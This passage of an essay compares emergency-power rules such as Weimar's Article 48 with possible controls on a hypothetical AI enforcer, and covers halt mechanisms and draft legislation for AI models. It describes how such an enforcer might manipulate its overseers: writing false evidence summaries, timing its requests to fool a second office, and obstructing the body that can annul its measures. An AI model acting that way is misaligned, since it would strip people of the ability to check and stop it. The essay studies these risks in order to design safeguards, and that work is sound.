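People who oppose a prior vote say that a debate takes too long in an emergency. The strength of this objection depends on the emergency. Hours matter in a sudden attack, and a rule that didn't allow for this would probably be broken on the first day. But police can arrest attackers and clear buildings under ordinary law, so only the extra powers have to wait for the vote. Rome usually completed its procedure in two or three days, and the Korean Assembly was much faster.

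Rossiter's provisional declaration and the Basic Law's rule for an attack already under way both let a government act before a vote. They are safe only if the vote follows quickly and officials have to reverse what they can if it goes against them. Hensel's warning about the decree of July 1930 applies here, since people had paid the taxes before a new Reichstag could object. But for most of Brüning's economic measures, the risk of delay is a poor argument against separation. The deficit had been growing for months, and the Reichstag was in session when he first resorted to decrees.

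### A captured or frightened legislature

A parliament can be formally independent and still do what the executive wants. India's parliament approved Indira Gandhi's emergency in July 1975, when her party had a large majority and the government was holding many opposition leaders in prison. The emergency lasted until March 1977. In Hungary, from 2020, a governing party with two-thirds of the seats repeatedly gave the government emergency powers, first over the pandemic and later over the war in Ukraine. The Enabling Act of March 1933 is the extreme case, because the government arrested some deputies and threatened others before the vote.

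Requiring a larger majority helps restrain an ordinary governing party, which is why the Basic Law requires two-thirds. India adopted the same remedy after Indira Gandhi lost power, in a 1978 constitutional amendment that requires the cabinet's written advice before the president can declare an emergency, a two-thirds vote in each house within a month, and a new vote every six months. But requiring a large majority did not protect the Reichstag in 1933, and it does not restrain a party that already holds enough seats. Rossiter's demand that crisis government include every group loyal to the constitution would help more, though he admitted that it was little more than a pious hope in a presidential system.

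Some lawyers doubt that any rule set in advance can limit emergency powers. The legal scholar Oren Gross argues that officials facing extreme danger should break the law openly and then ask the public to approve what they did. They would face punishment if the public refused, so someone else would still judge them, but only afterwards. Ackerman answers that once officials make a virtue of breaking the law, they have a reason to keep the public frightened. The public would then be judging officials under the influence of fear that those officials had stirred up.

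### Who holds the information

A parliament that votes on an emergency usually relies on the executive to tell it what is happening. If the Reichstag had been in session on the morning after the fire of February 1933, its members would have had little evidence except what Göring's police said they had found, and many would probably have believed it.

Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency, so that people with a motive to find errors can see the government's reports. The Basic Law obliges the government to inform the Joint Committee of its plans for a state of defence, so some members should know the subject before a crisis. It also helps if the powers lapse unless renewed by a vote, because a government that withholds evidence then risks losing that vote.

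The wording of the condition probably matters at least as much. Anyone can see whether an army has crossed the border, and the deputies in Seoul needed no intelligence report to know that there was no war. A "danger" to public order is harder to check, because it concerns events that have not happened yet and the evidence often comes from informers and captured papers. If the condition is that vague, a separate declaring office with no sources of its own may accept whatever the exercising office tells it.

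## What the separation would require of an AI enforcer

An AI enforcer would be an AI system mandated to enforce a minimal set of rules agreed on by groups with different values. No such system exists. Suppose several countries agree to ban a class of weapons but don't trust one another to police the ban. They could build an AI system to watch for violations and give it the means to stop them. The system would resemble a president under Article 48 if the agreement also gave it extra emergency powers, such as taking over a laboratory's computers, and let it decide when an emergency had begun.

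In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe something close to this. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They suggest that groups with serious disagreements might jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems the military means to enforce it. If most of the world's economic and military powers backed such an institution, they think it could pursue its goals for millions of years.

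They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable. They also think it might be good for an institution to resist all change except through a few approved routes, such as a democratic vote. A right to annul emergency measures would be one such route, and it would have to keep working for as long as the institution lasted.

### Five requirements drawn from Article 48

Each part of the Weimar arrangement that failed suggests a rule for an AI enforcer. The rules in the table below are inferences from German history, and no AI researcher has proposed them. Rossiter's criteria for human governments already cover the first two rows.

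| What failed in Germany | Requirement for an AI enforcer |
|---|---|
| The president found an emergency by using the powers | Another office must find that an emergency exists, publicly and with reasons, before the enforcer gains extra powers |
| Decrees had no end date | The extra powers lapse on a fixed date unless the declaring office votes to renew them |
| Hindenburg reissued in July 1930 most of what the Reichstag had just annulled | The enforcer cannot repeat an annulled measure without prior approval |
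| The president could dissolve the Reichstag | The enforcer has no power over the body that can annul its measures |
| The Staatsgerichtshof left the finding of danger largely to the president, and ruled after three months | An outside reviewer can examine the finding itself and suspend a measure quickly |

The rule against repeating a measure is the hardest to write. Hindenburg's decree of 26 July 1930 was not identical to the ones the Reichstag had rejected, and an AI system could produce any number of variants with much the same effect. Banning a second attempt "for the same reason" would probably work no better than it did for dissolutions under Article 25. A simpler rule would require prior approval for every emergency measure for some months after an annulment. The wait for approval would be a serious drawback if a second, unrelated emergency followed soon after the first.

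The fourth requirement covers more than dissolution. In March 1933 the government could arrest deputies and surround the building, so it did not need to dissolve the Reichstag. An AI enforcer that ran communication networks could delay a summons to a meeting of the annulling body, and one that policed the agreement could accuse the body's members of breaking it. So the agreement would have to keep the body's members, meetings, messages and money out of the enforcer's reach, even in an emergency.

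All five rules also assume that the agreement lists the extra powers. If the agreement allowed whatever "measures" were necessary, the enforcer could do most things without asking for a declaration.

Blockchains offer some evidence on how narrow such powers can be. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain by following the same rules. Lending and trading services built on blockchains are supposed to run without anyone's discretion, but many have emergency switches that freeze accounts or stop trading when a thief exploits a flaw. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and studied 52 emergency interventions closely. They sorted these interventions by how much each one stopped and who could trigger it.

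Interventions aimed at single accounts or features contained the damage about as well as those that halted a whole service or network, with average success of 43.5 per cent against 40.4 per cent. With 52 cases this difference means little, but there is no sign that broader powers worked better. Narrow interventions can, however, miss part of what they need to stop. In November 2025 the blockchain company Sonic Labs froze a suspected thief's accounts within two hours, but 78.5 per cent of the money still got away because the thief had authorised transfers from an address that nobody had frozen.

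One case in the same data complicates the rule on end dates. Balancer, a trading service, had designed its older pools of money so that the power to pause them expired after a fixed period. When a thief attacked in November 2025, the team contained the loss by pausing newer pools, but nobody could pause those whose period had run out. Balancer's end date applied to the ability to respond to any emergency, whereas the Weimar requirement would end only the powers granted for a particular emergency, and the declaring office could grant them again if a new one arose.

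In some ways an AI enforcer might be easier to bind than a president. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that developers could test a system in many simulated crises, and could regularly reset it to a version they had already tested. Nobody could have tested in advance whether Hindenburg would respect an annulment in July 1930. But such tests are reassuring only if the system behaves in a real crisis as it did in the simulated ones.

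### Evidence, speed and refusal

An AI enforcer would probably control the evidence of an emergency more fully than Göring's police did after the Reichstag fire, because it would run the sensors, read the data and write the summary. The declaring office might have no practical way to check that summary.

Finnveden and his co-authors have a partial answer. In a hard case, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI system, whose values have had no chance to drift, and ask it to judge. They recognise that the copy must first learn the facts, and that different summaries could lead to different judgments. They therefore suggest using many copies, giving each a different summary with the evidence in a different order, and letting them compare their conclusions.

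This should reduce the influence of wording, but it doesn't help if the record is false, because every copy would read a version of the same falsehood. The declaring office would need sources that the enforcer does not control, such as human inspectors or sensors run by the countries themselves. It should also hear from the accused party. In February 1933, such an office could have asked Bavaria's minister-president why he thought his Land needed no emergency measures.

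Speed is a second difference. The interventions that Elem and Talmon studied show how long different kinds of office take:

| Who could trigger the intervention | Typical time to contain the damage | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| A few people holding digital keys | About 30 minutes | 38 |
| An appointed council | 60–90 minutes | 9 |
| A vote of the wider community | Days to weeks | 5 |

Some thefts finish within a single block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain processes together, so even half an hour is too slow. An AI enforcer could act fast enough to stop them. But it could also do great harm before any assembly met, and might do something irreversible within minutes.

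The third difference concerns the people who carry out orders. The army's doubts helped to stop Papen's plan to postpone elections, and the soldiers' reluctance helped the Assembly in Seoul. *AGI and Lock-in* argues more generally that rebellions often succeed because soldiers or security forces join them or stand aside. If AI systems loyal to the institution replaced these forces, soldiers could no longer hinder a government or help a rebellion in these ways.

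*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats the same development as a danger, because a small group that controlled advanced AI could use it to seize power. It recommends that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties (hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group) and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

Human refusal doesn't always protect a constitution, as Ebert's government found when Seeckt would not let troops fire on other troops. An enforcer that reliably stopped when the declaring office told it to would be safer than an army that chose which orders to follow. But there would be no other safeguard if it failed to stop. Seeckt's army found its emergency powers a burden, and an AI enforcer might not, so a fixed end date would matter more for it.

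Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Parliaments, courts and newspapers can act as separate checks because each can understand what the government is doing. If an AI system were far more capable than all of them, these checks would weaken together, because each depends on being able to follow the system's reasoning. On this view, adding a reviewer to the office that declares an emergency might help very little.

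Rost's argument applies most strongly to a superintelligent enforcer, and he thinks better institutions could solve some of the problems he finds, including how to limit such a system's scope. He also proposes a useful test, that a body must be able to use its override with the abilities it has. The Reichstag's right to annul passed this test because deputies could vote against a decree without proving that it was unnecessary. A body overseeing an AI enforcer should likewise be able to end an emergency without first showing where the enforcer's analysis went wrong.

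### How much a second office would help

Having a separate office declare emergencies can reduce false alarms. Suppose the enforcer and the declaring office each wrongly see an emergency in 5 per cent of the cases where there is none, and the enforcer gets its extra powers only if both see one. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, of these cases.

If the two offices tend to make the same mistakes, the protection is much weaker. With an error rate *p* and a correlation *ρ* between the errors, the chance that both are wrong is

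*J* = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

At a correlation of 0.8 this is 0.0025 + 0.038, or about 4 per cent, so the second office prevents only about a fifth of the false alarms.

Because both offices must agree, either can also block a response to a real emergency. If each misses 5 per cent of real emergencies, the chance that at least one misses a given emergency is 2*p* − *J*. The table uses the same assumed correlation for both kinds of error.

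| Correlation | False alarms when both must agree | Real emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| 0.8 | 4.05% | 5.95% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

At a correlation of 1, the second office changes only how long a decision takes. Two copies of one AI model would probably be close to that end of the table. Models from different developers should be less correlated, which is a reason to extend Davidson and colleagues' advice on independent providers to the declaring office. But they may share much of their training data, and if both rely on the enforcer's sensors, a faulty sensor will mislead both. A human committee that reads only the enforcer's reports has the same weakness.

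In every row, requiring both offices to agree raises the rate of missed emergencies by as much as it lowers the rate of false alarms, compared with a single office. Both rates change by 4.75 percentage points if the offices' errors are independent, and by 0.95 if the correlation is 0.8. The correlation determines how much difference the second office makes, but whether it is worth having depends on how common real emergencies are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If one case in a thousand is a real emergency, requiring both offices is better as long as missing an emergency is less than 999 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easily true of a currency crisis but may not be true of an engineered pandemic.

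The calculation assumes errors are accidental, so it is far too optimistic if the enforcer seeks the powers. An enforcer could wait, as Papen did with the decree against Prussia, for a case that was likely to fool the other office. The risk would then depend on how often the enforcer could find or create such a case, which nobody knows how to estimate.

### Rules of 2026 for stopping AI systems

The rules that companies and lawmakers discussed in 2026 are about stopping AI systems, not giving them emergency powers. Even so, the rules must specify who determines that there is a danger and who acts on it.

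OpenAI has a central system, Control Room, for stopping the models in its own research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Depending on the risk, they raise an alarm or pause the job themselves. A paused job loses permission to run the model at its next request. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the infrastructure refuses all such requests until Control Room works again.

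This is part of a wider policy that OpenAI set out on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, with separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. During training, monitors automatically stop a job if they detect that the model has reached the internet, the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Anthropic, a rival company, had meanwhile been circulating a draft bill in the US Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the bill's terms. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or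 a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that the court's first order would last 45 days.

| | OpenAI's Control Room | Leaked draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the danger | The company's staff and monitoring models | A federal court, on the Commerce Department's evidence |
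| Who seeks or orders the halt | The company | The Commerce Department asks; the court orders |
| What they must show | A safety or security concern | An imminent risk of mass harm |
| Time | Up to 35 seconds after the decision | However long the court takes |
| If nobody can decide | The models stop | The model stays available |

OpenAI's system fails the separation rule because the company both finds the danger and orders the halt. This matters less than it would for a president, since a mistaken halt only interrupts the company's own research. The restart is more worrying, because a company under commercial pressure has reason to decide too early that a danger has passed. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning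 (training by trial and reward). Such a rule would put the burden on whoever wants to continue, much as Ackerman's votes do for governments, though it would be stronger if someone outside the company judged the documents.

The draft bill applies the separation rule strictly, to guard against the government. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

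*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement defending the approach by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, but that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody could use the power when needed. Mowshowitz replied that some AI accidents cannot be undone, so the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards. He added that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company.

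Cimino's concern about abuse is legitimate, as Article 48 shows. But the separation rule exists to restrain whoever gains power from an emergency. A halt order gives the government some power over a company, but for an AI enforcer the important effect is that it takes power away from an AI system. A court that took nothing on trust would be a good safeguard before anyone switched on the enforcer's emergency powers, but a dangerous obstacle if people needed to switch them off. The Basic Law makes a similar distinction by requiring different majorities to declare and to end a state of defence.

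### A short power to act first

If an AI enforcer always needed prior approval, it could not use its extra powers against an attack that ended before anyone could meet to approve them. The Basic Law makes an exception for sudden attack. A similar exception could let an AI enforcer use its extra powers before approval, but they would expire after a few hours or a day unless the declaring office confirmed them.

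Elem and Talmon offer a simple model for weighing such a power:

expected cost = *C* + Σ Pr(*h*) × (*T* × *D*(*h*) + *B*).

*C* is the trust a system loses merely because someone holds the power, and Pr(*h*) is the probability of an incident of type *h*. *T* is the time needed to contain the incident, *D* is the damage per unit of time, and *B* is the disruption the intervention causes. Acting first lowers *T*, which helps most when *D* is high. In their data, fewer than fifty incidents caused about 80 per cent of the losses that an emergency switch might have prevented, so most of the benefit comes from rare disasters.

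Their model counts *B* once, however long the intervention lasts. That may be reasonable for a pause in trading, but not for emergency rule over people. The suspension of rights in February 1933 did far more harm over twelve years than it could have done in a day. If *B* grows with time, a power that expires automatically looks considerably better than one that lasts until somebody ends it.

The main argument on the other side is the risk of false alarms. In the earlier example, with one real emergency in a thousand cases, an enforcer acting alone would raise about 53 false alarms for every real emergency it caught. Acting first would then be worthwhile only if the harm it prevented in a real emergency was more than about 53 times the harm done by a mistaken intervention. A temporary freeze on one laboratory's shipments might meet that condition, but destroying the laboratory almost certainly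 would not unless the evidence was far better than in the example.

The power to act first should therefore cover only narrow steps that people can reverse. The blockchain Sui followed roughly this pattern in May 2025, after thieves took about $220 million from a trading service called Cetus. The operators of the network's computers froze $162 million by refusing transactions from two addresses, which kept the money in place while others decided what to do with it. The operators took it back only after 90.9 per cent of the voting stake approved. The Sui Foundation abstained from the vote to stay neutral.

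A time limit alone would be weak protection against a system that works much faster than people do, and the limit should not depend on the enforcer's willingness to stop. OpenAI's Control Room suggests a way to build the limit in, since a job there cannot continue without a valid permission. An enforcer's emergency powers could require permissions that expire automatically and that only the declaring office can renew. The people who maintained that mechanism would also have to be independent of the enforcer.

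An attacker could exploit automatic expiry by keeping the declaring office from meeting until the powers ran out. A standby committee with members in several places would make this harder. The councils that Elem and Talmon studied contained thefts in 60 to 90 minutes, which suggests that such a committee could meet within hours. But those councils had a fairly narrow technical question to answer. Deciding whether a country has broken a weapons ban would probably take longer, so a limit of about a day seems more realistic than an hour or two. After that, the enforcer would still have its ordinary powers, but it should not be able to renew its emergency powers by declaring the same emergency again.
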